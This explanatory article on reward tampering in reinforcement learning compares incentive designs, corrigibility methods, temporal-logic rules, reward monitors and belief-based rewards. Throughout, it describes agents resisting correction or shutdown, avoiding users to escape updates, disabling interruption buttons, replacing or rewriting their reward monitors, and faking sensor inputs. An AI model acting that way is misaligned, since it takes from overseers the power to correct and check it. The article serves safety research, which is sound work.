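- The reward function is uninformative about state transitions, so knowing it does not help to predict the next state. This fails if a user's reaction to a change reveals something useful. Suppose a robot's user is likely to spend time in whichever room the user wants cleaned. The robot could alter its reward function, watch how the user repairs it, and learn where the user will be.
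- Rewards are state-based, meaning that the reward for a time step depends on the state at that step and not on the reward settings at that step. This fails if designers subtract a point whenever the settings differ from the original ones, a kind of penalty that, as noted earlier, can give the agent a reason to resist correction.

According to Claim 2 in their paper, under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. "Preserve" is meant loosely, since the agent only needs its later actions to remain optimal under its current function. It would have no reason to prevent a change that doubled every reward, for example.

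Claim 3 is that an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if the function is private and rewards are state-based. The agent plans as if it will not see later reward functions, so it doesn't matter whether they are informative. In the diagram of its objective, no path runs from a later reward function to any reward the agent counts.

The three-action game meets all the assumptions, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings will not fully meet them. They suggest judging case by case how badly an assumption fails and what the consequences are. The privacy assumption seems especially doubtful for a deployed system whose operators inspect its reward code and act on what they find.

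### When the first reward function is wrong

In the three-action game, the reward function is correct at the start, so an agent that protects it does what the designers want. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks. A wall is to the agent's right and the user is on the tile below, so the direct route to the rocks leads past the user and the correction.

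The considering agent predicts that after a correction it would stop gathering rocks, which is a loss under its current reward function. It therefore walks around the user, stays off the tiles that set the reward, and gathers rocks. Judging plans by the current function removes the agent's reason to change that function, but gives it a reason to avoid the user, which is also tampering, as explained earlier.

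The ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks, but has no reason to avoid the user. It passes the user, receives the correction, and gathers diamonds from then on. It accepts the correction only because the user is along its route. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there.

Which agent is better depends on whether accidents are a greater worry than mistakes in the reward function. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues noted that considering agents have further drawbacks. If an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the utility it expects.

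An agent could avoid time-inconsistency by using its first reward function throughout. In the three-action game, an accidental flip would then be harmless, because the agent would never use the new sign. But a user's correction would have no effect either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this objective for AI systems that serve people, treating a person's changing preferences as the reward function. In one example, Bob, a conspiracy theorist, wants to see more conspiracy theories. A system that serves his initial preferences keeps showing him these theories, and if he lost interest, it would try to draw him back in.

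The same objective can also move people away from the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is. His preferences change as a side effect of living the life that the objective rewards, even though the objective does not reward the change itself.

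In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to make an agent prefer to accept updates, so that acceptance no longer depends on a tie between accepting and refusing. In his example, an agent must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can refuse the request, or take a detour beforehand to press a button that prevents such requests. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent takes the detour. If they reward it for accepting, it goes back to the tile to trigger more requests.

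Hudson's method lets the agent refuse any update without penalty. It rewards each action with the long-run value the action would have if the agent refused updates, plus a small bonus if the agent accepts them. The agent maximizes only this immediate reward. Suppose that, without a shutdown, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9, and that the bonus is 0.1. The agent then earns 10.1 by taking the direct route and accepting shutdown requests, 10 by taking the direct route and refusing them, and at most 9.1 by taking the detour. It therefore takes the direct route and shuts down if asked.

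This works for updates that arrive through channels the designers have specified, provided that any action blocking those channels earns the agent at least slightly less reward under the current reward function. If the button were on the direct route and pressing it didn't reduce that reward, pressing it would score the same as leaving it alone, so the method reduces the problem of indifference but does not eliminate it.

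### A version for agents that learn from experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that learn from a store of past experiences. Each experience consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. When a new experience has a surprising reward, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies' behaviour with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score.

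The researchers tested the method in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. One gridworld was a version of rocks and diamonds with a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary learners exploited flaws like this one. Agents with the check did about as well at the intended tasks as agents trained on the intended reward. In five of the seven tasks, so did agents whose reward estimate was frozen after the initial training, with no further checks. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from a good initial estimate, though in one game removing the check brought reward hacking back.

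To get a good estimate, the agent needs initial data free of hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in safe versions of the games, such as one with the switch removed. For the robot tasks, random behaviour was enough, because it rarely triggered the flaws. In a box-moving game, agents without this initial training did no better than ordinary learners. The checks also made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

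The comparison has to look more than one training step ahead. Comparing the agent before and after a single step did not reliably prevent hacking, because by the time a new experience had changed the agent's behaviour, its estimates were already higher for the new behaviour. An agent whose reward function is a learned estimate can therefore gradually tamper with the standard it judges by, unless that standard stays fixed long enough to expose the change.

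Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimate of the intended return is never off by more than ε, then learning from an accepted experience lowers the intended return by at most 2ε, compared with training without it. The factor of 2 appears because each copy's score can be off by ε. This guarantee is of little use if the estimate is poor. If the initial training has already taught the agent to value a hack, the check will accept that hack.

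Like a considering agent, the method forecasts how an experience would change later behaviour and judges the result by current standards, so it would presumably have the same trouble with correction. If the agent had learned to value rocks and a user began to reward diamonds, the method could discard the new experiences as harmful. The researchers warn that a badly calibrated starting estimate can entrench bad preferences.

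### Learning the intended function

An agent can try to find out what its reward function should be, instead of protecting or ignoring a function that can change. Everitt and colleagues describe two such designs, both aimed at what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable learning.

A direct learning agent maximizes the intended reward function itself. It doesn't know what that function is, so it gives each candidate a probability and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule when it receives data from the user. Suppose it considers "rocks" and "diamonds" equally likely, and the user then says "diamonds". If the agent assumes the user names the right object 90% of the time, the probability of "diamonds" rises from 50% to 90%.

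In the diagram, the intended function points directly to the rewards, and no action can affect that function. The user's data can affect rewards only through what the agent learns and then does. Claim 4 is therefore that the agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended function. As counterparts of the three earlier assumptions, the claim assumes that the data do not directly affect the state or the rewards, and that the intended function does not directly affect the state. In the gridworld, a direct learning agent that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible, even if this means a detour.

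Designers have to supply the model that connects the user's data to the intended function, which is the main drawback. The agent cannot learn this model from experience, because it never observes the intended function or the rewards that function would give. If, in the model, the user named the right object only half the time, the probability would stay at 50% and the agent would ignore a valid correction. One proposal is to model the user as acting more or less rationally to get the task done, but this poorly describes data that the agent has tampered with.

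Direct learning is also easy to implement incorrectly. A programmer might have the agent form its best guess from the data so far and score all future plans with that guess. This produces an ignoring agent, which has no reason to seek out the user. A true direct learning agent has to work out what it would have learned by the end of each possible future, which can take a lot of computation.

The other design uses a counterfactual reward function. The agent predicts what its implemented function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and scores its actual behavior with that function. If the safe policy in the gridworld is to go to the user and stay there, the implemented function would have come to reward diamonds. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict this, so it gathers diamonds whether or not it visits the user. Claim 5 is that, under the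 original three assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one.

With this design, the designers don't have to specify how the user's data relate to the intended function, provided that the agent can learn how users make updates and that the process would work the same way under the safe policy. However, the agent may ignore a correction that the safe policy would not have prompted. For example, if the agent breaks a vase and the user adds a penalty for breakages, the agent can disregard the penalty because the user would not have added it under the safe policy, where the vase would not have broken. Predicting what would have happened under the safe policy can also take a lot of computation.

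Both designs let an agent prepare for changes it expects. Suppose the rock in the three-action game starts at +1, and a user will set it to −1 after the first reward, whatever the agent does. An ignoring agent has no preference between starting with "diamond" and "rock", since either way it expects both objects to be in the goal after two actions. If it starts with "rock", it can't get the rock out again, so its observed total is at most 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. An agent with a counterfactual reward function, whose safe policy is to wait, foresees the change and starts with "diamond", for a total of 3.

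Neither design rules out harmful ways of getting information, such as forceful interrogation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with the ignoring agent's approach, so that the agent disregards changes to the learning process when it plans. It would still plan for updates to its reward function but would have no reason to stop a user from replacing the process that makes them. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off and leave the agent with its current function. None of these designs deals with false inputs to the reward function. The paper proposes other remedies for that problem, including rewards based on the agent's beliefs.

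### Counting only some of an action's effects

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues apply the same principle to any part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. The designers choose a protected variable Z and a default action d. The agent scores each possible action by the utility that would result if the action had its usual effects on everything else, but Z took the value Z(d) that it would have under the default. The agent's action cannot affect this score through Z, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

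The designers also have to choose how to estimate what Z would have been. They can simulate a default policy, use a rule for how Z normally changes, or hold Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues point out that current-reward-function optimization treats the reward function as Z and holds it at its present value, while simulating a default policy gives a counterfactual reward function. With any of these methods, the incentive returns if the estimate depends, even indirectly, on the agent's action.

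One example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, while the short way earns 10 but is blocked by a person, whom the agent could push into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path. The short way then looks worthless, so the agent takes the long way and earns less than it could have by using the person as a means.

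If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent does take the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version that acts at random a tenth of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average reward to 1.43. The ignoring agent in the three-action game does much the same when it flips the sign by chance and then pushes in the rock. Both agents have a reason to exploit the change once it has happened, even though they have no reason to cause it.

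Path-specific objectives require a causal graph that separates the protected part from the rest, which may be hard to draw for a real system. Experiments alone also cannot determine the scores beyond a single time step, because they would require a run in which the agent's action changed the ordinary state while the protected variable developed as if the agent had taken the default action. In a real run, the ordinary state influences both the protected variable and the reward, so the two effects are mixed. The designers therefore need a simulator or further assumptions about the causal relationships.

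Even a perfect simulator would not remove the side effects mentioned earlier. Farquhar and colleagues observed them in a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned reward for clicks, and users became more interested in whatever it showed them. When the researchers used a path-specific objective to protect users' preferences, the preferences drifted more slowly, but they still drifted because accurate recommendations kept showing people more of what they already liked. The change caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Randomly chosen recommendations also changed users' preferences somewhat.

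## How is a rule against tampering written in temporal logic?

In temporal logic, a rule against tampering is a formula that every run must satisfy, describing how the agent's actions, the reward function and the user's updates may relate. The obvious formulas each allow some tampering or forbid something legitimate. A designer can make the formula the agent's objective, so that the agent has a reason to comply. But if the agent maximizes a reward that a program computes from the formula, it may get more reward by replacing the program.

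### From permitted steps to a formula

The list of permitted pairs of states and actions that Everitt and colleagues use to define tampering is almost a temporal formula already. Suppose the labelling function attaches the statement "ok" to every position where the state and action form a permitted pair. The rule is then

G ok,

or "always ok". A formula like this, which checks each position by itself, is called an invariant.

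In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the permitted pairs must exclude stepping on the tiles that set the reward, which is easy to mark, and walking around the user, which is harder because "around" describes a route and not a single step. Designers could mark the squares beside the user as off limits, but on a more open map an agent could push rocks without ever coming near. LTL can state directly that the agent must not push a rock before it has visited the user:

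(¬push U visit) ∨ G ¬push.

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or", so the agent either refrains from pushing until it visits or never pushes at all. Whether a push breaks this rule depends on what happened earlier, so a set of permitted pairs can express the rule only if the state records whether the agent has visited.

Both rules are safety properties, meaning that any violation can be detected from a finite part of the run. According to Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, part of a tutorial on a language for specifying software, every invariant is a safety property, but some safety properties are not invariants. The rule about visiting the user is a safety property that is not an invariant.

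### Forbidding the action or the change

In the three-action game, the simplest rule is G ¬flip, which works because "flip" is the only action that reverses the sign. Suppose the game had a fifth action, "load", which reads in a settings file and also reverses the sign. The game would then have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 plans, and G ¬flip would allow the 64 that contain no flip. One of these is (diamond, load, rock), which earns the same observed total of 4 as the original tampering plan. The designer can add "load" to the rule, but has to think of every way to reverse the sign in advance, much as someone drawing a causal influence diagram has to think of every arrow.

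A rule about the result avoids this problem. Let "changed" label any position where the reward function's settings differ from those one position earlier. Then

G ¬changed

allows only the 27 plans that use neither "flip" nor "load", and it would also catch a third route that nobody had thought of. The labels must cover the state after the last action, or a flip at the very end would go unnoticed.

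However, a rule against all changes also forbids the user's corrections. If the user will correct the sign whatever the agent does, every run violates the rule.

To allow corrections, the designer can require that an authorized update accompany every change:

G (X changed → update).

The arrow means "if … then", and "update" labels the positions where an authorized update arrives. The "next" here has to be strong because a weak next would make "X changed" true at the last position of a run. The rule would then require an update there, and even honest play without updates would violate it. The earlier rule that the sign must be unreversed at every next position needed a weak next, so the right version depends on the formula.

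As written, the rule checks only that some update arrived. If the user adjusts the diamond's value and the agent flips the rock's sign at the same step, the formula is still satisfied. More detailed labels can fix this. For instance, the rule could allow the sign to become +1 only when an update specifies that value.

The larger weakness is that the formula can't rule out tampering that counts as authorized. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that writes its own wireless update. This agent would satisfy the formula if "update" meant any message that arrived over the manufacturer's channel. Requiring a digital signature would stop the agent unless it could get the key. But the agent might still mislead the user into signing a bad update, which would also satisfy the formula.

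### Accepting corrections

None of these formulas prevents an agent from blocking an update that the user has sent. A natural addition is

G (sent → F applied),

meaning that every update the user sends eventually takes effect. This is a liveness property, one that no finite part of a run can violate. If the update has not taken effect after a thousand steps, it still might at the next one. In a run with no fixed end, nobody could ever catch the agent breaking this rule, and the agent could go on collecting reward from the uncorrected function in the meantime.

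*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) makes the general point that "eventually" is rarely what people want. They want a result within two seconds, say, and that is a safety property because the violation is plain once two seconds have passed. For corrections, a deadline of two steps gives

G (sent → X (applied ∨ X applied)).

With weak next, an update that arrives too close to the end of the run does not count as a violation. But when the version without a deadline is interpreted over finite runs, "eventually" means "before the run ends", so an update sent at the last position breaks the rule even though nobody resisted it.

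Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes the effect of deadlines to the fact that time always moves forward. *Hints and Principles* states that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification, and an agent that only waits satisfies G ¬flip. But a reinforcement learning run advances even when the agent waits, so a pending update can become overdue. Adding a deadline changes the rule itself, because no property is both a safety and a liveness property, apart from the trivial property that every run satisfies. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) extends this result to properties with numerical values.

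Both versions have a gap because they hold in any run where the user sends nothing. In the gridworld, the agent that walks around the user never receives an update, so it satisfies both. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) shows that trained agents often satisfy rules vacuously. In one test, a simulated taxi had to revisit a maintenance location if it ever entered a warning zone. Every trained policy avoided the zone, so the taxi never had to revisit the location.

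In a second test, an agent had to cross a frozen lake. Some routes crossed a square that obliged it to visit a reset point later, while other routes of the same length did not. Agents that earned a single reward for satisfying the whole formula tended to avoid the obligation. In 44 of 50 runs, they avoided it more than equally successful agents did on average. This was harmless on the lake, but an agent that learned to avoid receiving corrections in the same way would be tampering.

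Bacchiani checks for vacuity by asking whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if the required response were impossible. For a formula about corrections, a run is no evidence that the agent accepts updates if it would pass even when no update could ever take effect. Testers therefore need runs in which the user sends updates.

### What the labels have to supply

Much of the work of specifying tampering falls to the labelling function.

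| Rule | Formula | What the labelling function has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Only permitted steps | G ok | A verdict on every pair of state and action |
| No flips | G ¬flip | The agent's action, in whatever form it takes |
| No changes | G ¬changed | A comparison of the reward function now and one step earlier |
| Only authorized changes | G (X changed → update) | The same comparison, and a way to tell authorized updates from others |
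| Corrections take effect | G (sent → F applied), or the version with a deadline | A record of what the user sent, and a check that the reward function now matches it |

In the first formula, the label "ok" contains the whole judgement about what counts as tampering. The other formulas divide that judgement into smaller questions, some of which a program could check. For example, software can detect a change to a file by comparing its contents at each step. This would miss a change to another file that the reward program relies on, so the designer still has to decide what belongs to the reward function.

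The label "sent" has to be recorded at the user's end. If it means that the agent's machine received an update, an agent that blocks the message also prevents the label, and the run passes. If several updates can be pending at once, each needs its own pair of labels, because otherwise one "applied" would satisfy the formula for all of them. The rule also assumes that the labels are true, but an agent able to falsify the reward function's inputs might be able to make them false.

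### The formula as the objective

A designer can discard the usual reward and have the agent maximize the probability that its run satisfies a formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes how most methods do this. They first translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the labels one position at a time. For G ¬flip, two states are enough, "no flip so far" and "violated". They then combine the automaton's state with the environment's state, so that the agent can track its progress through the formula, and build a reward that leads the agent to satisfy it. In Shao's assessment, earlier methods with guarantees needed far too much data, and it was unclear how to choose the settings on which the guarantees depended.

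In the three-action game, suppose the objective is "the diamond is eventually in the goal, and the agent never flips". Of the 27 plans without a flip, 19 include "diamond". Those 19 plans score 1 and all other plans score 0, including (diamond, flip, rock). The agent has a reason to avoid flipping, which is stronger than having no reason to flip.

Bacchiani tested an objective of this kind in a gridworld where a button disables the mechanism for interrupting the agent. Agents trained on the ordinary task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. When the reward came from the formula "eventually reach the goal, and never press the button", no agent pressed it, with either of two methods for turning the formula into a reward. These agents satisfied the formula half the time, the most the game's randomness allows. This is good evidence that a formula can outweigh an incentive to disable oversight,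 at least in a small game where the agent cannot alter the labels.

Such an objective also gives the agent reasons to care about everything else in the formula. If the objective includes G ¬changed, the agent has a reason to stop the user from correcting the reward function. If a correction is certain, every plan scores 0 and the agent has no preference among them. If the objective requires updates to take effect within two steps, the agent has a reason to discourage updates that might miss the deadline. The rule about authorized changes seems safer because it gives the agent a reason to protect the reward function from outsiders but no direct reason to resist the user. It also gives the agent no direct reason to seek out the user.

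### What formulas and rewards can each express

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. It defines one formalism as able to express another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. LTL ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the formula. Reward machines, another of the 17 formalisms, track events with a finite set of internal states and can switch reward functions when the internal state changes. LTL and reward machines can each express rankings that the other cannot.

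The example that only LTL can express has two states. The agent starts in the first, where at each step it can stay or leave for the second, and it can never return. The formula is "never enter the second state", and entering that state can be read as tampering. One policy always stays, and another leaves with probability 0.001 at each step. Runs in this comparison are infinite, so the second policy is certain to leave eventually. It therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0, the same as a policy that leaves at once.

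No reward machine gives this ranking, because the comparison discounts later rewards, so a small change in policy can change the total only slightly. Suppose each step that begins in the first state earns 1, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Always staying then gives a total of 10, leaving with a probability of 0.001 per step gives about 9.91, and leaving at once gives 1. Rare tampering therefore reduces the total reward very little, even though it counts as total failure under the formula.

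That difference depends on runs being infinite. In a run with three chances to leave, the policy with the 0.001 probability satisfies the formula 99.7% of the time. For runs of fixed length, a reward machine can match the formula by giving a reward of 1 at the end if the run satisfied it and 0 otherwise.

A single LTL formula cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. Each policy produces one run, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so there are only two possible scores. For example, the plans (diamond, wait, wait), (wait, diamond, wait) and (wait, wait, diamond) have intended totals of 3, 2 and 1, but no formula can rank them in that order.

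With "eventually the diamond, and never flip" as the objective, a run that tampers scores 0, the same as a run that fails without tampering. An agent that can no longer reach the diamond therefore has no incentive to avoid flipping, and neither does one that has already flipped by accident. A designer who considers tampering worse than failure needs several formulas with different weights, or a numerical reward alongside the formula.

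Subramani and colleagues considered only policies that choose actions from the current state, though their negative results also hold for policies that use the history. They let formulas refer to every transition in the environment, so they did not address how to find labels. They also did not compare how hard the objectives are to optimize. Their results therefore don't show which formalism a designer should use in practice.

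### Reward monitors

A single reward at the end of an episode can be very hard to learn from. In one of Bacchiani's gridworlds, agents with this kind of reward did not find a policy that satisfied the formula in any of 28 runs, even after two million training episodes in some checks. Agents that were also rewarded for getting closer to satisfying the formula succeeded in all 28. The extra reward did not change which policies were best.

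*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) presents programs that turn a formula into a reward at every step. These programs, called monitors, use a graded version of LTL for finite runs, in which a statement can have any value from 0 to 1. "Always" takes the lowest value so far and "eventually" takes the highest. Suppose the label "intact" gives the share of test inputs on which the reward program returns the expected output. If its values over a run are 1, 1, 0.9 and 1, then "always intact" has the value 0.9. In the experiments, graded monitors did at least as well as true-or-false ones, and in some environments they led to better task completion and faster learning.

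The monitors treat safety requirements differently. After a violation, they give a fixed penalty, which may be zero or negative, for the rest of the run, so the agent cannot make up for an unsafe action later. Adalat and Belardinelli count a formula as a safety requirement if it contains no "until" or "eventually" after being rewritten so that "not" applies only to atomic statements. The correction rule with a deadline qualifies, but the version with "eventually applied" does not.

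### Replacing the evaluator

A monitor can impose a penalty only while it is running, and a monitor that computes the agent's reward is itself an implemented reward function. Suppose a monitor in the three-action game gives the usual rewards until the agent does something forbidden, and −10 at every step from then on. The plan (diamond, flip, rock) then earns 1 − 10 − 10 = −19, so the agent no longer gains by flipping. Suppose the game also has a "replace" action, which installs a program that always gives a reward of 10, and the formula forbids this action too. In Everitt and colleagues' model, each reward comes from the function in force at that step, so the plan (replace, wait, wait) earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, compared with the 3 the agent can earn without tampering. This plan violates the formula but incurs no penalty, because "replace" removes the monitor.

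Letting the old monitor assign one last reward before the replacement took over would help a little. The plan would then earn −10 + 10 + 10 = 10, still more than the 3 from honest play, and a penalty above 17 would deter it. In a run of 1,000 steps, however, honest play earns 1,000 and the replacement gives 9,990 after the first step, so the penalty would have to exceed 8,990. The new program could also give more than 10 per step. A penalty can work only if the monitor detects the replacement in time and the designers can limit how much reward a replacement could give.

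A monitor has to store whether a violation has occurred, so an agent that can write to that memory could change "violated" back to "no flip so far" without replacing the whole program. Adding a temporal formula to the reward thus gives the agent one more thing to tamper with.

The remedy is current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent scores each plan with its current formula. The plan (replace, wait, wait) then scores 0 under the formula that forbids "replace", whatever reward the new program would give. This requires a model that predicts the labels, and the agent must not be able to change the formula while it plans.

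Agents that learn only from the rewards they receive have no such separate standard. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, note that standard algorithms assume a secure reward function and can do badly without one. They instead train the agent on approval, and collect that feedback separately from the actions the agent takes. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper for a certain class of corruptions. Designers can also put the temporal logic formula in a separate component that blocks forbidden actions, so that compliance doesn't depend on a penalty.

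## What can either formalism do about falsified reward inputs?

An intact reward function still rewards the wrong thing if the agent falsifies the function's inputs. A causal influence diagram can represent this as another path from an action to a reward. Designers can often remove the agent's gain from falsification by scoring it on what it believes instead of what its sensors report, if the reward function can read those beliefs correctly. Temporal logic has no remedy of its own, because a formula applies only to labels. If the agent can falsify the labels, a run can satisfy the formula while the agent breaks the rule that the formula was meant to express.

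### The path through the observations

In the diagrams so far, the reward function had direct access to the state. To model input tampering, Everitt and colleagues put an observation in between. At time t, the agent and the reward function both receive

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; θᴼₜ),

where θᴼₜ stands for the relation between the task-relevant facts and the observation. Input tampering moves θᴼₜ outside its intended range, which designers have to declare because the graph does not contain it.

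Claim 6 is that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. The relevant path, A₁ → θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, does not pass through the settings of the reward function, so protecting those settings cannot cut it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with another version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent's camera covers only four tiles, and the reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can step on a special tile to, in effect, tape a small picture of a diamond over part of the lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four parts of its view with these pictures and then walking to the goal area.

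An agent that shares its sensor with the reward function has some reason not to falsify the sensor's readings, because it needs accurate observations to choose good actions. If the reward function has its own sensor, the agent can falsify those readings and still observe accurately, so the overall incentive to tamper is stronger.

### The delusion box

In the extreme case, the agent can choose its observations freely. Ring and Orseau model this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can turn each real observation into whatever it wants to observe.

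A reinforcement learning agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1. Suppose the agent believes the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r if the box exists but goes unused. The expected reward is at least P if the agent uses the box, and at most P × r + (1 − P) if it doesn't. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

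Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would produce the observations that count as success, and an agent that tries to predict its observations would feed itself a predictable sequence. Both would cut themselves off from the world, while the reinforcement learning agent can overwrite only the reward and keep the rest of its information accurate. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it learns little from the output of its own program.

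In a second model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learning agent that can already set its own reward to 1 then only needs to protect its code. Ring and Orseau find that, in a simple version of this model, the optimal agent behaves exactly like one designed only to survive.

Their box overwrites the reward itself because they treat the reward as part of the observation. Everitt and colleagues instead put the box around the reward function's inputs. In both cases, the agent gets full reward without doing anything useful.

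### A sensor that counts false diamonds

Suppose the three-action game has a fifth action, "fake", which adds a false diamond to the sensor's report. The reward function gives +1 for each reported diamond and treats the rock as before. Honest play still earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but the plan (diamond, fake, fake) earns 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

No plan earns more than 6, and four plans earn exactly that: three fakes, or two fakes and one "diamond" in any order. Since (fake, fake, fake) is one of them, the agent is indifferent between delivering the diamond and leaving it where it is. If the sensor had worked as it does under honest play, these four plans would have earned between 0 and 3. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the sensor under every optimal policy.

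Current-reward-function optimization does not help against falsified inputs. The initial reward function rewards reported diamonds, and "fake" does not change that function, so the agent still scores (diamond, fake, fake) at 6. An agent that considers time-inconsistency would even have a reason to protect the function whose inputs it falsifies.

Designers could instead hold the sensor fixed when they score a plan, as path-specific objectives do with a protected variable. The plan (diamond, fake, fake) would then score 3. Scoring plans this way requires a model that predicts where the diamond is separately from what the sensor will report. An agent that plans with a model of the world may already make such predictions.

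### Scoring what the agent believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the state of that model, so observations matter only as evidence about the environment.

In the three-action game, an agent that knows what "fake" does will not mistake a faked diamond for a real one. When the report rises from 1 to 2 after a fake, the agent still believes that the goal contains one diamond.

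| Plan | Reported diamonds | Total from reports | Believed diamonds | Total from beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diamond, wait, wait | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| diamond, fake, fake | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| fake, diamond, fake | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| fake, fake, fake | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The agent no longer gains anything by faking, and it loses a point if faking delays the diamond. But once the diamond is in the goal, the agent is indifferent between "fake" and "wait", much as the ignoring agent was indifferent to flipping the sign.

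In Hibbard's example, the agent has a reason to leave its sensors alone. Three hidden true-or-false variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one has a 1% chance of breaking it at each step. The agent observes two of the variables and earns utility by matching the third. It can overwrite its observations, but it would then miss the breaks and match the third variable less often.

Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment, because once the agent has an accurate model, it can predict everything without looking. The three-action game is deterministic, but adding chance to it would not be enough to discourage faking. If the diamond sometimes rolled out of the goal, the agent could still subtract its own fakes from the report and work out whether the diamond was there. An agent scored on its beliefs has a reason to avoid falsification only if it destroys information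 the agent needs.

### When beliefs can still be worth manipulating

The gain disappears in the game because the reward is proportional to the number of diamonds the agent believes are in the goal. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the diamond is in the goal. If it updates by Bayes' rule with a correct model of its sensor, its average belief after the next report will also be 40%, however the sensor behaves. Tampering with the sensor can make the agent more or less certain, but it cannot raise that average.

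A reward with a threshold, by contrast, can give the agent an incentive to make its sensor worse. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the agent is at least 50% sure that the diamond is in the goal, and 0 otherwise. With an accurate sensor, the agent gets the reward 40% of the time. But it could adjust the sensor to report a diamond every time there is one and two-thirds of the time when there isn't. A report would then leave the agent exactly 50% sure, and reports would come 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 80% of the time, doubling its expected reward.

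A higher threshold reduces the problem. If the agent had to be 95% sure, the best adjustment would raise its chance of reward only from 40% to about 42%. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a reward function could give reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which amounts to a high threshold.

The graphical criterion cannot distinguish a proportional reward from one with a threshold. In the combined model of Everitt and colleagues, the observation affects the agent's belief Bₜ, and the belief affects the reward, so the path A₁ → θᴼ₂ → O₂ → B₂ → R₂ exists with either reward. The case for belief-based rewards depends on how the agent updates its beliefs and how the reward function uses them, which the arrows do not specify.

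### What the beliefs have to be like

Above all, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent stores separate counts of real and fake diamonds, and the reward function mistakenly adds them. The plan (diamond, fake, fake) then earns 6 again. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could exploit such mistakes by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. In a trained neural network, the beliefs may be spread over many numbers whose meaning nobody has written down.

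The beliefs must also be accurate. An agent that thought "fake" delivered real diamonds would believe there were three and score the plan at 6. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause simpler failures first. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself. This reply is weak for errors that make a plan look better than it is, because an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to choose one it overrates.

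The agent also needs a reason to represent the task-relevant facts. If it learns its model by predicting future observations, the model has to represent the real diamond only if some possible observation depends on it. Otherwise, the model could predict every report perfectly without representing the diamond. In the three-action game, some reports do depend on the real diamond, because pushing it after a fake adds one to the report, while pushing it a second time adds nothing. In the gridworld with the camera, taping on a fifth picture clears the lens and shows the agent what is really there.

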